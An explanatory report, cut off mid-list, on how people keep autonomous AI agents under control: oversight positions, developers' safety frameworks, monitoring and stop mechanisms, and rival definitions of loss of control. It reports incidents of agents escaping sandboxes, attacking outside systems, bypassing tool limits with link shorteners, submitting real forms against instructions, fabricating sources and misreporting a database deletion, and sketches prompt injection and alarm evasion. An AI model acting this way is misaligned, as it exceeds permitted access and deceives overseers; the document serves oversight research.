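# Human control of autonomous AI systems: why there is no common standard and what one could be built from

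## What does it mean to keep an autonomous AI system under human control?

Human control of an AI system is the ability of authorised people to limit what the system does, watch it, and correct or stop it in time to make a difference. Engineers and psychologists have for decades studied how people supervise automatic machinery in aviation, nuclear power, factories and weapons. AI agents have now brought the problem to ordinary offices. These are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools, without a person approving each step. Agents can work on their own for hours, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and people use them to write and debug code, manage email and shop. Governments, companies and researchers have published a good deal of advice on keeping such systems under control, but they have not agreed on a single standard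 with common terms, requirements and tests.

### How an AI agent works

There is no settled definition of an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act, the main European law on artificial intelligence, does not define the term. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also finds no consensus on a definition. Most descriptions overlap, however. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools.

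The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own it can write a command to delete a file but cannot carry it out. The surrounding software, which many engineers call the harness, carries out such commands. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as the layer through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and resumes work. Tools are the functions available to the model, such as "list the files in this folder" or "send this email". Credentials are the keys and passwords used by other computer systems to identify the agent and determine what it is allowed to do.

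These parts run in a loop. The harness sends the model its instructions and a list of tools, and the model responds with a request to use one. The harness carries out the request with the agent's credentials and returns the result to the model, which then makes its next request. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, describes an agent as repeatedly planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. The model never accesses a file directly. If it requests that a file be deleted, either the harness or the storage system can refuse.

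IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, which people often confuse. Action-space is what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself what to do next, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. Organisations grade autonomy on several rival scales. An agent that is only allowed to read files can be highly autonomous and still do little damage to them.

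In a hypothetical case, a company tells an agent to cut its cloud storage bill. The agent runs on one firm's model and another firm's agent software. It takes about 1,000 actions a day, most of them trivial, but its credentials allow it to permanently delete files.

### The four functions of control

Control over the storage agent divides into four functions: limiting what it may do, watching it, intervening, and answering for the result.

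The first step is to limit what the agent can do. IMDA recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task needs. It also prefers limits that the surrounding system enforces to limits that exist only in the agent's instructions. The company could tell its agent never to delete anything important, but it would then depend on the model to follow the instruction and judge importance correctly. It could instead issue credentials that do not permit permanent deletion. The second limit is far more dependable, but an agent that cannot permanently delete anything will save less money.

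Watching an agent means comparing its behaviour with a benchmark for what it should be doing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers of oversight. At the real-time layer, a person checks individual outputs and can stop or change them. At the systemic layer, developers look for patterns across many tasks and redesign the system. At the compliance layer, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. A log of 1,000 actions a day supports all three, but logging counts as watching only if a person or an automatic alarm checks the log.

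Intervening covers refusing a request, correcting a plan, pausing or stopping the agent, and undoing what it has done. Gaube and colleagues say this requires the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the power to take it. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, add self-control, since an overseer must also be able to decide against the system's output. A usable stop mechanism has to bring the agent to a safe state. If someone halts the storage agent halfway through moving a file, the file might be incomplete in the new location and already gone from the old one, so a safe state here means at least one complete copy of every file. Undoing an agent's actions is even less certain to work, and in January 2026 NIST was asking companies how far anyone had put "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" of such actions into practice.

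Answering for the result means that identifiable people must explain what happened, repair the damage and change the arrangement. In IMDA's view, the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do, but the number of firms involved can make it unclear who is accountable. The storage agent involves at least three firms: the developer of the model, the provider of the agent software, and the company that deployed it. Nannini and colleagues show that EU law gives each of these roles its own duties. People can also be held accountable for harm they had no real means of preventing. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without agency.

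### One run of the storage agent

An engineer starts the agent on a Monday morning with the instruction to cut the bill by a fifth.

| What happens | Where control could act |
|---|---|
| The company issues credentials and the engineer types the instruction. | Limiting: the company chooses which folders the credentials open and whether they allow permanent deletion. Answering: it names the person who owns the run. |
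| The agent makes several hundred requests to list folders, file sizes and dates of last use. | Watching: the harness logs every request. |
| The model produces a plan: move old files to cheaper storage, remove duplicates, delete backups that nobody has opened for a year. | Intervening: the engineer edits or rejects the plan before any file changes. |
| The agent moves files and removes duplicates. | Watching: an alarm sounds if the volume of deletions passes a threshold. Intervening: the engineer pauses the run. |
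| The agent reaches a backup folder that holds the only copy of the company's old accounts, and requests its permanent deletion. | Limiting: the storage system refuses, or keeps the files recoverable for 30 days. Intervening: the harness holds the request until a person consents. |
| The bill falls. Three months later an auditor asks for the accounts. | Answering: the logs show who approved what, and the three firms work out who must put it right. |

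The plan in this run follows from the instruction without any malfunction, but the date of last use is a poor guide to whether a company still needs a file. IMDA lists permanent deletion among the actions that should wait for a person's approval, but the approval step helps only if the engineer can see from the request what is at stake. An engineer would probably approve "Delete 41 unused backup folders, saving $900 a month", but might not if the request added "no other copy exists". IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and refusal by default when no approver is available.

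Once the files are gone, watching and intervening can protect only the files that remain. For the lost accounts, people can only answer for what happened. This is why limits and prior approvals matter so much for irreversible actions. The 30-day holding period is valuable because it keeps the deletion reversible during that time, which gives people a chance to notice the mistake.

No single firm holds all the controls, either. The model developer can train its model to pause when unsure, the software provider builds the approval steps and the log, and the company sets the credentials. Anthropic observes that attackers can still exploit a well-trained model through a poorly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. A rule that applied to only one of the three firms would leave out much of what determines whether the accounts survive.

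### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Discussions of oversight usually describe a person's position relative to a "loop", a term long used in the debate over autonomous weapons. The European Commission set out three positions in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A human in the loop intervenes in every decision cycle of the system. A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitors its operation. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social and legal effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

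Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the first two more sharply by the person's causal role, in particular by what happens if the person does nothing. A person in the loop has to contribute before the process can produce a decision, whereas a person on the loop can divert a process that otherwise runs by itself. If the storage agent waits for the engineer's consent before deleting a folder, the engineer is in the loop, and the folder stays if the engineer doesn't respond. The message might look nearly the same on a screen if the agent instead announces that it will delete the folder in ten minutes unless someone objects, but the engineer is then on the loop, and the folder is deleted if no one responds.

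The positions require different things of people. A person in the loop has to give attention and judgement to every request. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 requests would take more than eight hours, and the Commission conceded that intervening in every cycle is often "neither possible nor desirable". If someone clicks "approve" all day without thinking, each action still depends on that click, but Baum and Laux do not count such a person as an overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that agents which ask their users for approval blur the line between user and overseer. For example, an engineer who wants the bill down by Friday has an interest in approving deletions.

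A person on the loop faces a different strain, because they must stay alert to a process that mostly goes well and that they are not shaping. Baum and Laux, drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", think this may make effective oversight harder. They also distinguish live supervision from delayed review and advance control. Delayed review, such as reading the previous day's log, can improve later runs but cannot recover files that have already been lost. Advance control means setting boundaries before a run and revising them with experience. Baum and Laux expect it to remain workable where agents act too fast for anyone to follow.

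Being in command requires authority more than constant monitoring. A head of IT can rule that no agent may access the finance archive, or that the savings are not worth the risk, without watching the agents' actions. But they must know enough about the business to make that decision and have the authority to enforce it.

One person can hold several of these positions at once. The engineer might be in the loop for permanent deletions and on the loop for transfers to cheaper storage, so saying that an agent "has a human in the loop" means little without specifying which actions.

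Even then, sources may define the terms differently. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) reserve "on the loop" for low-risk systems, a condition absent from the other two accounts. They illustrate "in command" with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions about safety risks in a clinical trial. If the process cannot go ahead without the researcher's decision, Baum and Laux would call that researcher "in the loop". Two companies could therefore use the same phrase in good faith for quite different arrangements.

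### Frameworks, standards, laws and conformity assessments

The documents that tell organisations how to control AI systems differ in how binding they are. A framework is an organised set of principles or practices, usually voluntary and without a pass mark. IMDA's is one. So are the expert guidelines behind the European Commission's three positions, and the Commission described those guidelines as non-binding. If the storage company adopted either framework, nobody could say that it had failed to meet it.

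A technical standard is a document agreed by a recognised standards body that gives requirements or guidance for common use. Following one is normally voluntary, although contracts and laws can give it legal effect. A law binds everyone within its scope, but legislators often write in general terms. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) examines Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The Article does not specify how good the oversight must be to count as effective.

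In the EU, harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply. Nannini and colleagues describe a draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight that was still a working document in early 2026. Article 14 would probably not apply to the storage agent anyway, because their survey of common agent types does not class coding and infrastructure agents as high-risk in themselves.

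In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body checks that a system or organisation meets stated requirements. This works only if the requirements are specific enough to check, and most frameworks were not written with that in mind.

### What a common standard would need

A common standard for the storage agent and others like it would need shared definitions, requirements, and a test that two assessors would score the same way.

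The definitions must specify what counts as an approval, a stop or an irreversible action. Otherwise, one firm could call the ten-minute objection window an approval step and another could deny that it is one. The requirements then state what must be true of the system and which of the three firms must ensure it. For instance, a requirement might say that an agent may not permanently delete the only copy of a file until an authorised person has consented.

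The test is the hardest of these to supply. Langer and colleagues contrast checklists with empirical tests. An assessor with a checklist checks whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer has been trained. Two assessors would probably give the same answers, but those answers would not establish that the engineer would have caught the deletion of the accounts. An empirical test comes closer to establishing this. Assessors could slip several harmful deletions into a week of ordinary requests and count how many the engineer refuses. Such studies take time and expertise, their results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat them as software and staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using an empirical test where the checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered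 compliant", because a company can always argue afterwards that its arrangement was the best available.

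## How do AI developers and users control their agents today?

The largest AI developers each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy for managing severe risks from their own models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic released the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to write one, and four more have joined since. Laws in California and the EU now require something similar from some developers.

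These policies are about catastrophes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, deals with severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs over $1 billion. A storage agent that deletes a company's old accounts would do far less harm than that, so the policies offer little guidance to businesses that deploy ordinary agents. But the developers also run agents in their own research and testing. Several of those agents got out of control in 2026, and the developers' accounts of these incidents describe in some detail how they control agents in practice.

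### What the policies have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 policies that companies had published by December 2025, quoting the passages that match each of nine elements. All 12 describe safeguards for models in use, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need stronger safeguards. Nine give conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development.

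The counts are based on what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. Two companies can also be counted as having the same element but mean different things by it. For example, Microsoft and xAI both count as having thresholds, but Microsoft uses qualitative ones because it wants flexibility while the science is young, whereas xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks.

Loss of control was a minor part of these policies. Companies most often covered the threats of biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Only Naver and xAI listed loss of control by name. Google DeepMind had a category for misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Magic had one for models that copy themselves and keep themselves running, and Microsoft had one for "advanced autonomy". These categories overlap a good deal, but a model could fit one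 company's category without fitting another's.

Several companies have rewritten their policies since METR compared them. Meta's policy then covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Its replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control as a third area. Anthropic has issued five new versions of its policy, and OpenAI has added a second framework to its first. More of the leading developers now address loss of control directly than a year ago, though in different ways.

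### What triggers action, and who decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treats misalignment together with machine-learning research. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the company asks for a safety case, a reasoned argument that severe risks are acceptably low.

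| Developer | What triggers action | What the developer must do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People rely heavily on AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act alone and deceive, so that sabotage with catastrophic results is plausible. | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring in place and the overall risk. | The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer |
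| OpenAI | A model reaches a higher tier of autonomy and ability to deceive. In the top tier, monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion. | Add safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable, or hold the model back. | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a "critical" level in machine-learning research. Stealth and situational awareness have a "tracked" level. | For critical levels, make a safety case before general release. | A corporate governance body |

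Anthropic's threshold depends partly on where a model is used, while OpenAI's tiers depend only on what it can do. Suppose a model can do expert-level software work and reliably hide its actions from monitors, but its developer keeps it on an isolated computer. It would reach OpenAI's second tier but might not cross Anthropic's threshold, because nobody relies on it and it has no access to anything sensitive. If the developer then connected the same model to the systems used to train new models, it would probably cross Anthropic's threshold too.

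The duties also differ in strength. OpenAI's rule bars the release of a model with too much remaining risk, but OpenAI itself judges how much is too much, based on the "totality of available evidence". It describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. It also doesn't list safeguards for each tier.

Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that all developers make a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The evidence would probably include restrictions on what models can access, code review, monitoring, and tests of whether models tend to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but won't guarantee it, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

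According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic weakened this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in some situations, for instance when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

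A threshold also has to be measurable. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and needed more subjective assessments than it would like. Outsiders would struggle to check either condition in the current policy. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

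OpenAI's older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and may define catastrophic risk differently from the newer document. Models rated "High" need safeguards before release, and those rated "Critical" need them during development. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 "High" for cybersecurity, which should have triggered protections against the model behaving unpredictably or deceptively during heavy internal use. Some experts doubted that OpenAI had properly put these protections in place, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

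Outsiders have a limited role. Anthropic must obtain an external review of its risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. A trust that helps govern the company can also ask for one. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. The 2026 update to Google DeepMind's framework added a section on governance, which Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls thin. Frontier Risk considers the update an improvement overall but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

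### Limits that did not hold

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got past barriers meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had found weaknesses in research infrastructure that several workloads shared, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The barriers were weaker than OpenAI thought, and the company has since concluded that it should not depend on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) alone.

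Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its models attacked real organisations during security exercises. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* explains that the instructions told the models they had no internet access, but the test environments were set up to allow it. In the January 2026 case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its practice target, which made the task impossible. After trying and failing eight times to leave the exercise, it found a machine that belonged to an outside organisation, assumed it was part of the exercise, and gained administrator access.

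The control on the agent's internet connection failed there, and so did the one that should have let it give up. Anthropic found that the possibility of the machine belonging to an unrelated party came up in only 1% of the model's blocks of reasoning. A person watching the run might have recognised the mistake quickly. An alarm triggered by the model's repeated attempts to quit would also have been a useful warning.

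Anthropic reported less serious cases in October 2026, when it disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, including several sites run by federal, state and local government agencies in the US. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes most of the behaviour as persistence, with a model working around a restriction when it should have stopped. One unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In another run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

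In the best-known case, Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thought the model was probably making up sample content and did not mean to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam. A block on submitting anything to a live site would have prevented this, even if nobody had foreseen that the model would reach a page about a homicide.

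Models can also get around limits built into software. Anthropic restricts the length of web addresses that some of its tools will fetch, to block certain unwanted actions, but several models bypassed the restriction with free link-shortening services. Anthropic has now cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models without it.

That is much harder once an agent has real work to do. OpenAI's employees can give agents access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. For such uses, the company relies more on the model's training, safeguards in the surrounding system and live monitoring. A business that asks an agent to book travel or answer customers' emails is in much the same position, because it can't keep the agent offline.

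### How long it took to notice

The false police tip went out on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28. The January attack became public only in September.

OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It has since built a monitoring system that works in stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

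OpenAI requires monitoring during evaluations and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, whenever these involve tools and a model at least as capable as its Sol model. It requires monitoring of its more capable Astra models whenever they use tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, which may make smaller developers hesitate.

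There is some evidence that the new system works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident and found that the system would have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. The break-in at Hugging Face came more than 30 hours after that point. But OpenAI had built the system with this incident in mind, so the replay was a fairly easy test.

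In a real incident on September 20, a model in training exploited a mistake in the network's settings and reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. This is only one case, and it doesn't show how many incidents the system misses, but the contrast with 72 days is large.

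Anthropic has a similar goal, which it calls "eyes on everything". It intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI systems to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models.

### Stopping an agent

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a stop mechanism for its research systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job that involves agents must have an approved safety case and receives an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the number is still valid. To stop a job, a researcher or a monitoring system cancels its number, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails, so agents cannot keep running unchecked.

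OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs. An agent's own code is a poor place for a stop button because a mistake in that code could disable the button. The same reasoning favors limiting an agent through its credentials rather than its instructions.

The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the job. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, up to 30 minutes could pass before an alert and another 30 before staff had to act. A run could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first detected a problem, and a faster stop button would barely shorten that time.

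Control Room also does not guarantee a safe state. CIOL points out that the rest of the job may keep running without the model. A task the model had half finished stays incomplete. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system, or figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many alarms were false.

The mechanism covers OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI has a separate way to take a whole deployment offline for the models it serves to customers. Taking a deployment offline would be a drastic response to one misbehaving agent at one company, so the storage company would still need its own stop mechanism.

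### Reporting what went wrong

Developers have also been slow to disclose incidents. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six cases. In one, from October 2025, a model that could not find the information it needed uploaded a file to a public hosting service and then cited it as a source. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

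Under OpenAI's process, researchers report incidents to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. The company acknowledged that there is "no industry-wide framework with explicit standards" for disclosing such incidents and offered its own as a first step. It hopes to develop more objective criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators.

Anthropic discloses risks mainly through a report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed publicly. This schedule depends on how dangerous a model is, whereas OpenAI's disclosures depend on whether something has gone wrong, so comparing the two companies' documents would not show which had more trouble with its agents. Anthropic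 has, however, agreed to an independent investigation by METR into the four attacks during security exercises.

### In what sense a common framework is absent

The developers share many ideas but have no common set of definitions, duties and tests. Most use capability thresholds, and the incidents have pushed OpenAI and Anthropic towards stronger isolation and wider monitoring. But OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing a run binds only OpenAI, and each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough.

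Developers continue to release new proposals separately. On September 28, 2026, Nvidia released an open-source platform with security layers to stop agents from breaking out of their sandboxes. A day later, OpenAI published guidelines for safer training, which include keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment. The storage company could not have used them to decide when its agent should ask for permission. OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration for now, because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

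In its own policy, Anthropic asks developers for strong arguments that their systems are safe, but concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. It suggests that standards organisations and auditors could do this on a voluntary basis until governments set up a system.

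## What do organisations disagree about when they speak of control?

Anthropic suggests that standards organisations and auditors could judge a developer's safety arguments, but this would require agreement on what a developer must show. Organisations currently disagree about what control must protect against, how to grade a system's autonomy, and who holds control when several firms share one system. Careful wording could remove some of this disagreement, but the rest arises because organisations face different risks and would bear different costs.

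### Error, hijacking and resistance

Suppose the storage agent deletes the only copy of the company's old accounts. It may have inferred from the date of last use that nobody needed the files. Or an outsider may have planted a document in the archive telling AI agents to delete backups, and the model followed it as though the engineer had written it. More worryingly, the model may have learned in training that alarms keep it from finishing its work, and so split the deletions into batches too small to set one off.

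The company loses its accounts in every case, but each case requires different protection. A clear approval request could prevent the plain error. To block the hijacking, the company would have to restrict which documents the agent reads and what its credentials give it access to. An agent that works around alarms might also write a misleading approval request, so the facts in the request would have to come from the storage system. The company would also have to prevent the agent from tampering with the log and the stop mechanism.

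Organisations use the phrase "loss of control" for different parts of this range. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues looked for a definition that governments could act on and found none. They work at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people and evade safety tests. Some of the definitions they reviewed apply only to systems more intelligent than humans, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The definitions also differ on whether they concern control or oversight, and on whether the loss is permanent or nearly so, or people could regain control.

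Definitions from older industries were little help. Loss of control can mean an aircraft leaving its flight path, a car turning away from the driver's intended course, or a nuclear operator losing track of radioactive material. In defence it can mean an adversary taking over a weapon, which is closer to the case of the planted document than to that of the misread date.

Stix and colleagues then focused on two definitions that large groups of experts had negotiated. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and OpenAI uses nearly the same words. The International AI Safety Report's definition covers only AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". A hijacked agent is under somebody's control, so it would probably not meet the report's definition,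 but it could meet the Code's.

One incident illustrates the differences. In 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a live database although its user had told it not to change anything. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that year defines loss of control broadly, to include a system behaving contrary to its instructions. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), discusses the same incident and offers another definition.

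| Source of the definition | What loss of control requires | Does the database deletion count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. | Yes, if read literally. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters intended this. |
| International AI Safety Report | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way back. | No. People regained control easily. |
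| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any of several behaviours, including acting against instructions or beyond the intended scope. | Yes, on its face. |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | The operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. | It is an "indication" of the risk. |
| Stix and colleagues | Severe harm that is difficult or impossible to contain. | No. It is a "deviation". |

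Stix and colleagues based their own grades on scenarios in the literature. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. They plotted these by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

This gave them three grades. A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people eventually contain it with difficulty. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. Eight of the scenarios were bounded, four were strict and none were deviations, so Stix and colleagues concluded that the phrase "loss of control" should not cover incidents like the database deletion.

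The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is less firmly grounded than the method might suggest. It is set at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion, so a line at $10 billion would have fitted them equally well. The researchers had also selected works about the implications of future AI progress, which are unlikely to describe small accidents.

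Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence in their graph, so no scenario could score low on one and high on the other. An agent that did little damage but kept copying itself to new servers would be very hard to stop. Many people would call that a loss of control, but the graph has no good place for it. The researchers acknowledge that economic impact is an imperfect measure and that their boundaries are not exact.

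Unlike Stix and colleagues, who look at outcomes, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues look at behaviour. They borrow a method that US intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to spot signs of a coming attack. Their seven warning signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal that only appeared correct in training, and gradual drift in behaviour. Even the storage agent's plain error might qualify, because the list includes cases where a system meets its stated objective but defeats the purpose behind it.

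Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take the database deletion much more seriously than Stix and colleagues do. After deleting the data, the agent created over 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the deletion could not be reversed, which delayed the recovery. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues interpret this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The fake records are alarming, but they do not establish a motive, because a model might invent data and give a wrong answer about recovery without trying to avoid correction. Anthropic gave a similarly innocent explanation for its model's false police tip.

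The IST report's six warning levels, numbered 0 to 5, are also open to interpretation. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 4 covers cases with three or more warning signs at once, strategic concealment or measurable harm. If Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are right about the agent's behaviour, the database deletion fits both levels. They do not say what the current level is.

Some of this disagreement is only about labels. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not claim that the company that lost its database had lost control in their sense, and Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine". Both groups could use an incident report that separately recorded what the agent did, how much harm resulted and how hard the agent was to stop. They might also agree on many safeguards. Stix and colleagues, like IMDA, recommend least privilege, which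 would help against error, hijacking and resistance.

But the label matters once a law or contract attaches duties to it. California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that leading developers must deal with and report. A narrow definition would mean less work for developers and fewer trivial reports for regulators, but also fewer early warnings. Stix and colleagues worry that false alarms will make people dismiss the whole risk, while Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think even a 5% chance of the worst case should make it a national priority. The storage company's lost accounts are worth far less than $1.4 billion, so a standard that covered only bounded and strict loss of control would exclude almost everything likely to go wrong there.

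Apollo Research's web summary *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends that laws and policies distinguish between the three grades. That would make the scope of those laws and policies clearer, but legislators would still have to choose which incidents to cover.

Both approaches have another gap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention "passive" loss of control, in which people stop meaningfully overseeing a system. An engineer who approves every request without reading it fits this description even if the agent does nothing wrong. None of the seven warning signs would reveal this, because they all concern the AI system's behaviour. Stix and colleagues exclude the wider problem of human disempowerment from their study because it is so uncertain.

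### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. According to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the practice goes back to a ten-level scale for controlling undersea equipment and later led to the levels of driving automation. There are now several scales for AI agents, and they measure different things.

The international vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), known as ISO/IEC 22989, defines "autonomy" unusually strictly. A system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that operates under such outside constraints is "heteronomous". It can also be "automated", meaning it works without human intervention under specified conditions.

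The storage agent is therefore automated and heteronomous, even if it runs unattended all night, because the company set its goal and can take away its access. Nannini and colleagues equate what people usually call full autonomy with the standard's fifth level of automation, and they regard autonomy in ISO/IEC's own sense as science fiction. The EU's AI Act, however, describes AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy". If the company signed a contract forbidding "autonomous deletion", the clause might rule out a great deal in the ordinary sense of the word but nothing under the standard's definition.

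Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user:

- At level 1 the user is an operator, who does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for help.
- At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who can edit the agent's plan directly and take over its work at any time.
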